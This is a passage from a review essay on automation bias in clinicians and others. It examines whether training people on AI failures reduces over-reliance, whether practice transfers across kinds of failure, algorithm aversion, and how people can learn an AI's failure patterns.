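Manzey and colleagues point out that over-reliance normally develops over months and years, but their experiments had to compress it into a few hours. They could not tell how this affected the size of the effects. Eighteen correct diagnoses in an afternoon are few compared with the thousands of correct outputs a radiologist sees in a year. On the other hand, the students had known the system for only a day or two, and a specialist has much more knowledge to help them notice a wrong answer.

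Engineering students are reasonable stand-ins for control-room operators, but less obviously so for doctors. Still, expertise doesn't seem to eliminate the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners, and the more recent mammography studies found the same.

### Telling people about automation bias

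Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues had approached the problem differently in the 1990s, by varying what they told people about it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which students did tasks like an airline pilot's. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. An aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the map and gauges never did.

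One experiment compared students with and without the aid. When the aid failed to announce six events, students who had it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for those working alone. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that its recommendations were correct 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. This casts some doubt on the idea that failure exposure works by correcting people's estimates of how reliable an aid is.

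In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three kinds of instruction. The aid again made six recommendations that the other instruments contradicted.

| What the students heard about checking | Wrong recommendations followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's recommendations | 3.84 |
| They must check them | 3.31 |
| They must check them, because people tend to over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

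The briefing on automation bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Ordering students to check, adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation, or giving the student a partner made no significant difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Perhaps this is because people can check a recommendation when it appears, but can catch an event the aid doesn't announce only by watching the gauges constantly. Radiologists would likewise have to search every image on which the software has marked nothing, and a short talk about bias may do little to keep them doing so.

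It isn't clear that commission errors fell because the briefed students got better at telling the aid's correct recommendations from its wrong ones. Skitka does not report whether they also ignored more of the correct ones. The students may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, because they had just been told that people wrongly follow automated advice.

The briefing was a detailed warning rather than failure-exposure training. A fuller briefing might have produced some of the extra checking that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey obtained with staged failures, but the Berlin experiments did not test this. Their comparison group heard only that the aid could fail and that they should check it, which is closer to the instructions that had no significant effect in Skitka's study.

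### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems odd at first, because Manzey, who wrote the review with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, had two years earlier helped run the experiment in which training reduced complacency. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues again suggested that direct experience of failures might be an effective countermeasure, and that designers of operator training should consider it.

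The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". The students who heard Skitka's briefing still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, and the Berlin operators who had seen false diagnoses in training still did not check everything. None of the training in these experiments eliminated the bias, so a hospital that relied on training alone would still have clinicians acting on wrong advice.

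The review also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This fits the Berlin results too, because the operators whom the aid misled in the 2012 experiment had practised with it only while it made no errors. The finding shouldn't count against practice that includes failures, which is a different treatment.

The claim is wrong if "prevented" means "reduced", at least for commission errors after a briefing and for checking after failure exposure.

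## Does practice on one kind of failure help with another kind?

No course can include every error an AI will make, so the value of failure-exposure training depends partly on transfer, meaning better detection of kinds of failure the training did not include. For example, a radiologist who has practised on cancers that the software missed may next face healthy tissue that it wrongly marked. The direct evidence comes from two laboratory experiments on simulated process control, which did not find transfer but do not rule it out.

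### Training on misses, then testing on a false diagnosis

The Berlin operators who saw false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely while it reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which the automation missed faults during training. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions.

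All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For the exposure group, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. The students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes, so nobody could overlook the misses. For the group that was only warned, the aid caught all ten faults.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last, and diagnosed the rest correctly.

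| | Met misses in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first miss | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second miss | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Relevant readings opened before a repair (first nine faults) | about 60% | about 60% |
| Commission errors at the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

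(The last two rows give the average for all the students, because the groups did not differ detectably.)

Training on misses clearly helped students catch the first miss. The percentages fit 2 errors among 11 exposed students and 8 among 10 warned students, so two people seem to be missing from the count. Even if both were warned students who caught the miss, the difference would still be significant (p = 0.03, one-sided).

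By the second miss, the warned students did about as well as the others. In between, they had experienced only one live miss and two faults that the aid handled correctly. The single live miss had apparently taught them as much as two staged failures with feedback had taught the exposure group. In breast screening, this lesson is better learned in training because a live miss delays a patient's diagnosis, even though the training seems barely worthwhile in a simulator.

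None of this seems to have helped with the false diagnosis, which 17 of the 23 students followed. The groups are hard to compare at that point because the warned students had by then met two live misses themselves. The first nine faults are a better test, since only the exposure group had seen the aid fail. On those too, the groups checked diagnoses about equally.

However, an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest transfer effect. The published results imply that verification scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of about 0.28. With 23 people, the difference between groups would have had to be about 0.34, such as 0.43 in one and 0.77 in the other, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

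The students who caught the false diagnosis had checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly, opening 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. The two groups did not detectably differ in how closely they watched the system in quiet periods.

### Acting on alerts and resting on silence

Psychologists who study alarms call these two habits compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. "Reliance" has a broader meaning in "over-reliance", so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second habit.

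Compliance with alerts should depend on how often alerts are right, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is right. The two rates can differ widely. In the Norwegian screening data, only about 2.3% of the examinations that the software flagged involved a cancer, but about 99.9% of those it labelled negative were free of one. A radiologist who began to doubt the software's silence after a long run of false alarms would be wrong.

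Misses made the Berlin students watch the system more but did not make them doubt its diagnoses, while false diagnoses made them more doubtful but no more watchful. Bahner and colleagues consider this separation desirable, because people can only trust an aid appropriately if they distinguish the functions it performs well from those it performs badly. But it also limits what a course can achieve, because practice on one kind of failure may not help with another, and Bahner and colleagues advise trainers to include failures of every function.

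It isn't clear whether the students' trust was specific to each function or only their checking habits were. Someone who has practised watching gauges has not practised opening the right readings to check a diagnosis, however much or little they trust the aid. Telling trainees that the other function fails too might be enough if trust is the obstacle, but if habit is, they would have to practise each check separately. The general warning given to both groups did not stop most of the students from following the false diagnosis, which fits the habit explanation slightly better.

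False alarms may be an exception to this separation. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. One group had no alarm. The others had an alarm that was perfect, often missed problems, or often gave false alarms, and they knew which kind of error to expect.

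False alarms reduced both students' compliance with alerts and their reliance on the alarm's silence. Students whose alarm missed many problems responded to alerts as quickly as those with the perfect alarm (0.37 seconds compared with 0.41), but students with frequent false alarms took 1.69 seconds. The false-alarm group also followed the target less accurately while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a problem.

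In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found the same asymmetry with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". Making the green cues less accurate did not affect how students responded to red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were right, students stopped relying on green cues altogether, even though 90% of those were right.

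People may notice false alarms more easily than misses, but that can't be the whole explanation here, because both cues were equally visible and students got feedback after every image. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them check for themselves.

A trainer wouldn't want this spread from one kind of failure to another, because it made the students less willing to use correct green cues. In every condition, they would have done better by simply following the cues. False diagnoses in AutoCAMS probably didn't spread in this way because the alarm had correctly signalled a fault.

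### Could narrow training give false security?

A 2016 experiment compared training on two kinds of automation failure, misses and misdiagnoses. Forty-five participants spent three and a half hours learning to operate a simulated process with automation that repaired faults. The automation worked perfectly for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another and missed faults for the third. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with automation that failed in both ways. Those who had trained on misses showed very high automation bias when the automation misdiagnosed a fault.

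One possible explanation is that participants learned to trust any diagnosis the automation gave. During training, it sometimes missed a fault, but its diagnoses were always correct. If so, training on one kind of failure could be worse than no training.

The result doesn't establish that narrow training did harm. The group that trained with perfect automation had also seen only correct diagnoses, so evidence of harm would require the miss-trained group to have followed the misdiagnosis more often than that group did. A high rate among the miss-trained alone could just as well mean that their training made no difference. The Berlin experiment is slight evidence against harm. If seeing misses had made students more confident in the aid's diagnoses, they should have checked the first nine less than the warned students did, and there was no sign of that.

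The groups also finished training with different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the test. A trust questionnaire at the end of a course may therefore be a poor predictor of how people will use the AI later.

Another possibility is that wrong advice causes more errors than missing advice, whatever the training. The 2016 participants made many more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of failure. Participants diagnosed faults in another simulated process, using an aid that was right several times in a row. The aid then unexpectedly gave wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. Missing advice slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy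 much more. Neither group had seen the aid fail before, so earlier failures can't explain the difference.

Missing advice in that experiment probably differs from an automation miss in AutoCAMS. Someone diagnosing a fault can see that the aid has offered nothing, whereas a miss leaves the operator unaware that there is a fault to diagnose. Since 80% of the warned Berlin students overlooked their first miss, an aid's silence is not always a less serious failure than wrong advice.

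Clinicians also respond differently to wrong and missing advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) asked 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states to treat patients described in short written cases. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once, and an AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

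| On conditions where the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still left out needed treatments more often than they did without AI. They seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each of them had ticked a box before starting to confirm that it didn't mean this. Explaining this beforehand was not enough, but Jabbour and colleagues think more training with the tool might help.

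Prior experience with decision-support tools may also help. The share of needed treatments that clinicians failed to give rose by 2 percentage points among those who had used such a tool before and by 13 points among the rest. But the comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians who had used one were also older and more likely to be physicians, so it is weak evidence that familiarity with AI made the difference.

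### The failures clinicians would have to recognise

Clinical AI fails in more ways than the aid in AutoCAMS, and different failures call for different checks.

| Failure | Example | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | The software marks nothing on a mammogram with a small cancer | Search the whole image as if reading alone |
| False positive | The software marks a lung nodule where there is none | Examine the marked spot, if possible in another view |
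| Image artefact or poor image | A badly positioned ultrasound probe distorts what the software receives | Judge the image before reading the output |
| Unfamiliar patient | Software developed on adults reads a child's X-ray | Find out which patients the developers tested it on |
| Invented fact | A language model's draft report mentions a fracture that isn't there | Trace the statement back to the image or record |
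| Omitted fact | A language model's summary leaves out a drug allergy | Read the record itself |

Some of these failures depend on who is using the AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with one ultrasound AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. A course based on a fixed set of stored images would not show trainees the errors that their own scanning could cause.

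Other failures depend on which images the AI receives. According to *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI on chest X-rays, most such tools use only the frontal image, whereas radiologists also look at the side view. In that study, the AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who were using it. A false report of a nodule can lead to an unnecessary CT scan, and a false report of a collapsed lung could in the worst case lead to a chest tube.

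False negatives leave no such mark to examine. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports that AI assistance led pathologists to miss carcinomas, and identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable. If the Berlin results apply to medicine, a pathologist who had practised rejecting false marks would be no better prepared for false negatives.

Errors in text written by a language model may be the least familiar to clinicians. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* notes that radiologists overlook or misclassify findings but rarely report ones that don't exist. Seeing colleagues' mistakes would therefore prepare clinicians poorly for an invented finding. Fluent, confident wording might also make people less inclined to check, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

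Practice on one kind of failure seems most likely to help with another when the same check would expose both. A false mark and an invented fracture are both specific claims that the clinician can check against the image. With a missed cancer or an omitted allergy, there is no claim to check, so the clinician has to search for what was left out. Trainers could therefore organise cases by the check they require instead of by the software that produced them. This is conjecture, and searching a mammogram may have too little in common with searching a patient's record for practice on one to help with the other.

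Variety could also help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), a flight-simulator study, Landman, van Oorschot and van Paassen concluded that unpredictable and varied training improves how pilots handle unexpected situations. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* describes an experiment in which 21 airline pilots trained in two groups, one with predictable scenarios and the other with varied ones. The training included only half an hour of flight time. Controlling an aircraft after a surprise is different from noticing that an AI is wrong, but the principle is easy to apply. A session could mix missed cancers, false marks and correct outputs in random order, so that trainees would not know which check they would need next.

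That would differ from building a course around the most frequent mistakes. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recommends focusing on frequent mistakes when developing measures to prevent physicians' errors in breast imaging. Common errors are a sensible place to start, but if practice transfers poorly, such a course would leave clinicians unprepared for rare ones.

No known trial has had clinicians practise on one kind of AI failure and then tested them on another. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes trials of AI in radiology teaching, but most address a different question. In one, 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images alone, with computer assistance or with an expert. Their average scores were 38 alone, 52 with computer assistance and 54 with an expert. This shows that software can help teach residents to read images,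 but not whether they would notice when the software was wrong.

A clinical trial of transfer would ideally train one group on cancers the AI missed and another on its false marks, then test both groups on both kinds of failure. With only one trained group, researchers couldn't tell whether poor results on the unpractised kind meant that the training hadn't transferred or that those failures were harder to spot. If each group improved only on the kind it had practised, a course would have to cover every kind that matters, but a narrower course might be enough if both groups improved on both without rejecting more correct output.

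## Does seeing an AI err make people reject it when it is right?

It can, at least among non-clinicians. In several psychology experiments, students and online volunteers who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative. No known experiment has tested this with doctors. Of the two closest studies, one found that physicians kept trusting an AI that their patients' outcomes contradicted, and the other found that radiologists underused an AI that was more accurate than most of them.

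### Betting on a statistical model

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, report five experiments with 2,367 people, some in a university laboratory and the rest paid online workers. In three of the experiments, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read the application details of real past students and forecast each student's performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. In the other two experiments, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

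Four of the experiments varied what people saw beforehand. One group saw a series of the model's forecasts, each followed by the correct answer. Another saw human forecasts with the correct answers, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The human forecasts were usually the participant's own. Everyone then chose whether the model or the human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus.

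The model's forecasts were more accurate than the human's, which had 15–29% more error in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task. But in all four experiments, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform the human. Even they chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment this difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Seeing the human make mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

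The effect was not always large. In the biggest experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often a forecast would land within five percentiles of the truth. The bonuses show how often this happened.

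| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Their own forecasts | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| The model's forecasts | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| **True rate** | **17.8%** | **13.8%** |

Seeing the model's mistakes made people more realistic about it, since everyone had overestimated it to begin with. The trouble was that they remained about twice as optimistic about themselves as they should have been, or more. Participants who saw only the model's mistakes ended up thinking that they would beat it. (They gave these estimates after making their choice, so some may have been justifying it.)

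A course that shows clinicians only the AI's errors could distort their judgement in the same way. Scoring the trainees' own unaided answers on the same cases might not be enough to prevent this. People who saw both the model's results and their own were among the least likely to choose the model, even though they rated it above themselves on average.

However, Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants a different choice from the one clinicians face. In the first experiment, participants had to accept or refuse the model's next ten forecasts as a batch, before seeing any of them. Their choices therefore measured general readiness to reject (the criterion), but gave them no chance to tell good forecasts from bad ones (discrimination). A radiologist who has become wary of an AI can instead check more of its output, as the Berlin students did with their aid, and still accept most of it.

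### Explanations, control and first impressions

Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can restore some of the trust lost when people see it err. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it err, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

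This is a mixed result for trainers. Suppose a radiologist learns that the software missed a cancer because dense tissue hid the tumour's edges. The explanation might help her decide which images to search more carefully, or it might make the miss seem excusable, so that she goes back to trusting the software on all images, including those of dense tissue. A trust questionnaire would show a recovery in both cases.

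In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Clinicians usually have much more freedom, since they can dismiss any mark or recommendation, so they may be less inclined to abandon an AI altogether after seeing it fail. But they can also override it when it is right, so continued use doesn't show that they are using it well.

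People don't generally start out hostile to algorithms. In the first admissions experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 compared with 2.70 on a five-point scale). In a preregistered online experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people evaluating answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those from humans. This is consistent with the earlier work, which concerned what happens after people see errors, but it suggests that trainers shouldn't assume clinicians will arrive averse to AI.

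The strength of the reaction to errors also varies between studies. Dietvorst and colleagues ran their largest experiment, with 1,036 people, as a replication because some of their earlier, similar studies had produced weaker results. It confirmed the effect, which seems to be real. But the size of the effect in one task is a poor guide to its size in another, and forecasting airline traffic is very different from reading a scan.

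### More errors, or more surprising ones

A trainer must decide how many failures to show and which ones. Absurd failures, such as an AI missing a fracture that any medical student would see, could damage trust more than understandable ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults recruited online.

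Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and guessed each time whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five. For some participants the failures were on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the results and moved on to new diagrams, for which they would write the tool's instructions themselves. For each new diagram, they bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would receive $0.50 if it succeeded.

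The bidding rules made it best to bid exactly what that chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time and wanted to maximise average winnings would bid 90% of $0.50, or $0.45. The last column of the table shows this calculation for the success rate each group saw.

| Failures seen (of 10) | Average bid | Bid implied by the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
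| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, but people who had seen five errors bid only six cents less than those who had seen one, when the success rates implied a difference of 20 cents. Those who had seen the tool work nine times out of ten underbid the most, bidding as if it would fail almost half the time. Some may have disliked gambling or doubted their ability to write good instructions, so the low bids aren't clear evidence of distrust in the tool. Still, they suggest that people can undervalue a good AI after a single failure.

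Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones ($0.23 compared with $0.25, p = 0.16). But they lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is to them, so surprising errors may affect opinions more than use. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five failures on easy tasks than after five on hard tasks. Clinicians who are new to AI might react the same way, but the result comes from a subgroup and needs to be replicated.

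A teacher who includes a few absurd failures in a course therefore probably won't cause much more distrust than one who uses only subtle ones, but a session with many failures of any kind may lower reliance. However, Anthis and colleagues compared average bids across all the new diagrams, so the averages don't show whether people who saw failures on complex diagrams bid less for complex diagrams in particular. That would be a useful lesson rather than just a loss of trust.

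### Physicians who kept following a wrong AI

Algorithm aversion requires people to notice that the algorithm has erred. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), most physicians apparently did not notice the algorithm's errors. The participants, 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second, said they worked as doctors and had practiced for more than ten years on average.

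Each physician treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In both experiments, the labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

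| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

After 60 patients, the physicians still believed that the drug worked better for those the AI had labelled highly sensitive. When the drug did work, this meant they withheld it from many patients who would have benefited. In the second experiment, the physicians also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

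These results seem to be the opposite of algorithm aversion, but the two kinds of experiment gave people different evidence. In the forecasting tasks, participants saw each forecast beside the correct answer. Here, the physicians could not tell from any single patient that the AI was wrong. If a patient labelled highly sensitive took the drug and died, the label could still have been right, because even a good drug sometimes fails. The physicians had to track recoveries across dozens of patients and compare the two groups.

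The physicians would have found the comparison difficult even with careful notes. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with the high-sensitivity label and 17 with the other. If each recovery was an independent chance event, the recovery rates in groups of these sizes would differ by more than ten percentage points about half the time. Chance can't explain the average result, because it would favour each label equally often. But each individual physician had fairly weak evidence against the AI.

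The physicians' own choices weakened it further. In the second experiment, they gave the drug to most patients labelled highly sensitive, and many of those patients recovered. To learn that the drug was useless, they needed to see what happened to similar patients who didn't take it, but on average they left fewer than seven of the 30 untreated. Clinicians who act on an AI's advice in practice often have the same problem, because they don't see what would have happened if they hadn't.

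Vinas and colleagues also suggest that following the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the system was experimental or unreliable. Doctors ordinarily work within tested classifications and don't abandon them after a few surprising patients. This is a fair defence of the physicians' treatment decisions, but a less convincing one of their final judgements about the drug, especially in the second experiment, where they saw many untreated patients recover.

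The experiments did not include a comparison group that saw no labels or got the same labels from a person. An earlier version with lay internet users produced the same pattern without saying that the classification came from an AI. The physicians may therefore have been trusting labels in general rather than AI in particular.

None of this was strictly failure-exposure training, because the physicians never learned that the AI had made errors. But it shows why that part of the definition matters, since clinicians may work with a faulty AI for months without realizing it is faulty, even if they learn what happened to every patient.

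### Radiologists who gave a good AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI that gave the probability of each abnormality. A panel of five chest specialists provided the correct answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

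They hadn't ignored it, since their estimates moved towards the AI's when they saw it. To measure how far they moved, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is:

log-odds with AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds without AI)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that an abnormality is present and the chance that it is absent. A perfectly rational reader would give both sources full weight, so b and d would both be 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88.

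Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI contributes independent evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. The odds should rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71%. With the weights the radiologists actually used, the probability would rise to only 35%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as entirely separate evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were reading and so partly overlapped with their own judgment. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their estimates rose on average, although a reader who combined the two sources correctly would have lowered them. Seeing the prediction therefore made them less accurate when the AI was uncertain. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

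The radiologists needed to learn which of the AI's predictions to rely on. A general change in trust would not have taught them this. More trust would have given uncertain predictions more influence, and less would have led them to disregard more of the confident ones. A simple rule based on the AI's confidence would have helped somewhat in this experiment, because the AI did better than the radiologists when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but worse when it was uncertain.

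The study provides no evidence that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight because of earlier bad experiences. About 60% of them had used AI tools before, and the researchers did not vary what errors they had seen. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Before starting, all of them had seen figures on its performance and 50 example X-rays with its output, but they still did not use it well.

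### Who could lose from seeing more errors?

The findings on physicians and radiologists are easier to reconcile if we consider how much weight each AI deserved. The labels in the invented drug trial should have had no influence, while the X-ray software deserved more than the modest influence it had. A clinician who gave every AI the same moderate weight would rely too much on bad ones and too little on good ones. The physicians also had no prior knowledge of the disease, since it was invented, whereas the radiologists could compare the AI's prediction with their own judgment, based on years of experience.

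Radiologists can rely too little on an AI on average and still accept some of its errors. If they give its estimates even a little weight, their own estimates move towards the AI's every time, including when it is wrong. This may be why radiologists in the mammography experiments followed so many bad suggestions, though those suggestions were also much less detailed, giving a single category instead of a probability.

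For readers like those in the X-ray study, a course that only lowered trust in the AI would probably do harm. In the example above, halving the weight on the AI from 0.26 to 0.13 would lower the radiologist's final estimate from 35% to 28%, further below the 71% that the evidence justified.

Trainers can't easily guess which clinicians are at risk. With AI assistance, 48% of the radiologists improved on average, and according to work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. Those who knew their own accuracy better tended to gain more. A trainer could instead start with a short test that includes both right and wrong AI output. Clinicians who accepted most of the wrong answers would then practise on failures, and those who rejected many right ones would practise on cases where the AI had caught what they missed. No one appears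 to have tried this with clinicians.

A mixed set of cases would be simpler to organise. *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, suggests introducing each system with a library of test cases that show its strengths and weaknesses, but calls the design of such sessions an open research question. If the set included correct outputs, trainees who rejected everything would get some cases wrong. Telling trainees how often the AI errs in practice would also help, although the low bids for the diagram tool suggest that accurate figures alone may not restore confidence.

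The feedback needs to suit the kind of AI. For software that marks cancers, a biopsy can show that a particular output was wrong. For an AI that predicts who will respond to a drug, individual outcomes prove little, so a trainer would have to combine them. The physicians in the first drug experiment could have seen that about 19 of 27 treated patients with the high-sensitivity label recovered, as did about 12 of 17 with the other label. Those rates are almost identical, which would have been much easier to see in a table than across 60 patients shown in random order.

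## Can people learn the patterns in which a particular AI goes wrong?

People can learn these patterns to some extent. In one small study, people who learned where an AI tended to fail became better at predicting its failures, and in another, online workers made more accurate decisions after similar lessons. Results on other tasks were disappointing. No published trial appears to have compared clinicians who were taught an AI's failure patterns with clinicians who were not.

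A failure pattern is a describable group of cases on which a particular AI makes mistakes unusually often, such as chest X-rays taken at the bedside. A radiologist who knew that the software was weak on bedside X-rays could check those more carefully and still rely on the software for other images. Teaching patterns might therefore improve discrimination without lowering overall trust in the AI.

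### How to turn errors into lessons

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had learners work out the patterns for themselves. Fifty crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to an AI. The simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. In a teaching phase, the workers tried nine questions. After each one, they found out whether they and the AI were right, looked at related examples and wrote down a lesson.

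Although the AI's errors followed the topics perfectly, only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote the right lessons. The others wrote lessons that were too broad ("AI is good at people", when the topic was musicians), too narrow or irrelevant. On a 100-point scale of how closely answers matched the correct ones, the taught group scored 58.2 and an untaught group scored 57.6. The untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught workers who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group, but careful workers would probably have done better anyway.

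Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had software find and describe the patterns. Their method has five steps:

1. People do the task alone, then with the AI but without training. The researchers record who was right on each case and when people relied on the AI.
2. A neural network converts each image or question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
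3. An algorithm searches for regions, meaning clusters of similar cases, in which people would make fewer errors if they changed their usual habit. They might need to ignore the AI where they normally follow it, or the reverse.
4. A language model reads 15 cases from inside a region and five from outside, then writes a description. The algorithm looks for counterexamples: the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model revises the description to take account of them, and the cycle repeats.
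5. The learner answers a case from the region with the AI's output in view and finds out whether each of them was right. The learner then reads the description, the recommended action, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In the third step, the algorithm scores each region by its gain:

gain = errors people make with their usual habit − errors they would make by following the rule

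Suppose a region contains 40 images. People usually ignore the AI on these and get 12 wrong, while the AI gets five wrong. The rule "use the AI here" then has a gain of seven. The algorithm also rejects regions that are very small or very large, and those where no single action is best for most cases.

An example from the paper illustrates the fourth step. One region consisted of night-time images of highways without cars. The language model's first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars. The algorithm then found a busy city street at night that fitted this description but lay outside the region. After two revisions, the description specified an uncongested highway.

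### A gain on road images, none on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons with crowdworkers on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from image-recognition software. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering academic subjects, with help from the language model GPT-3.5.

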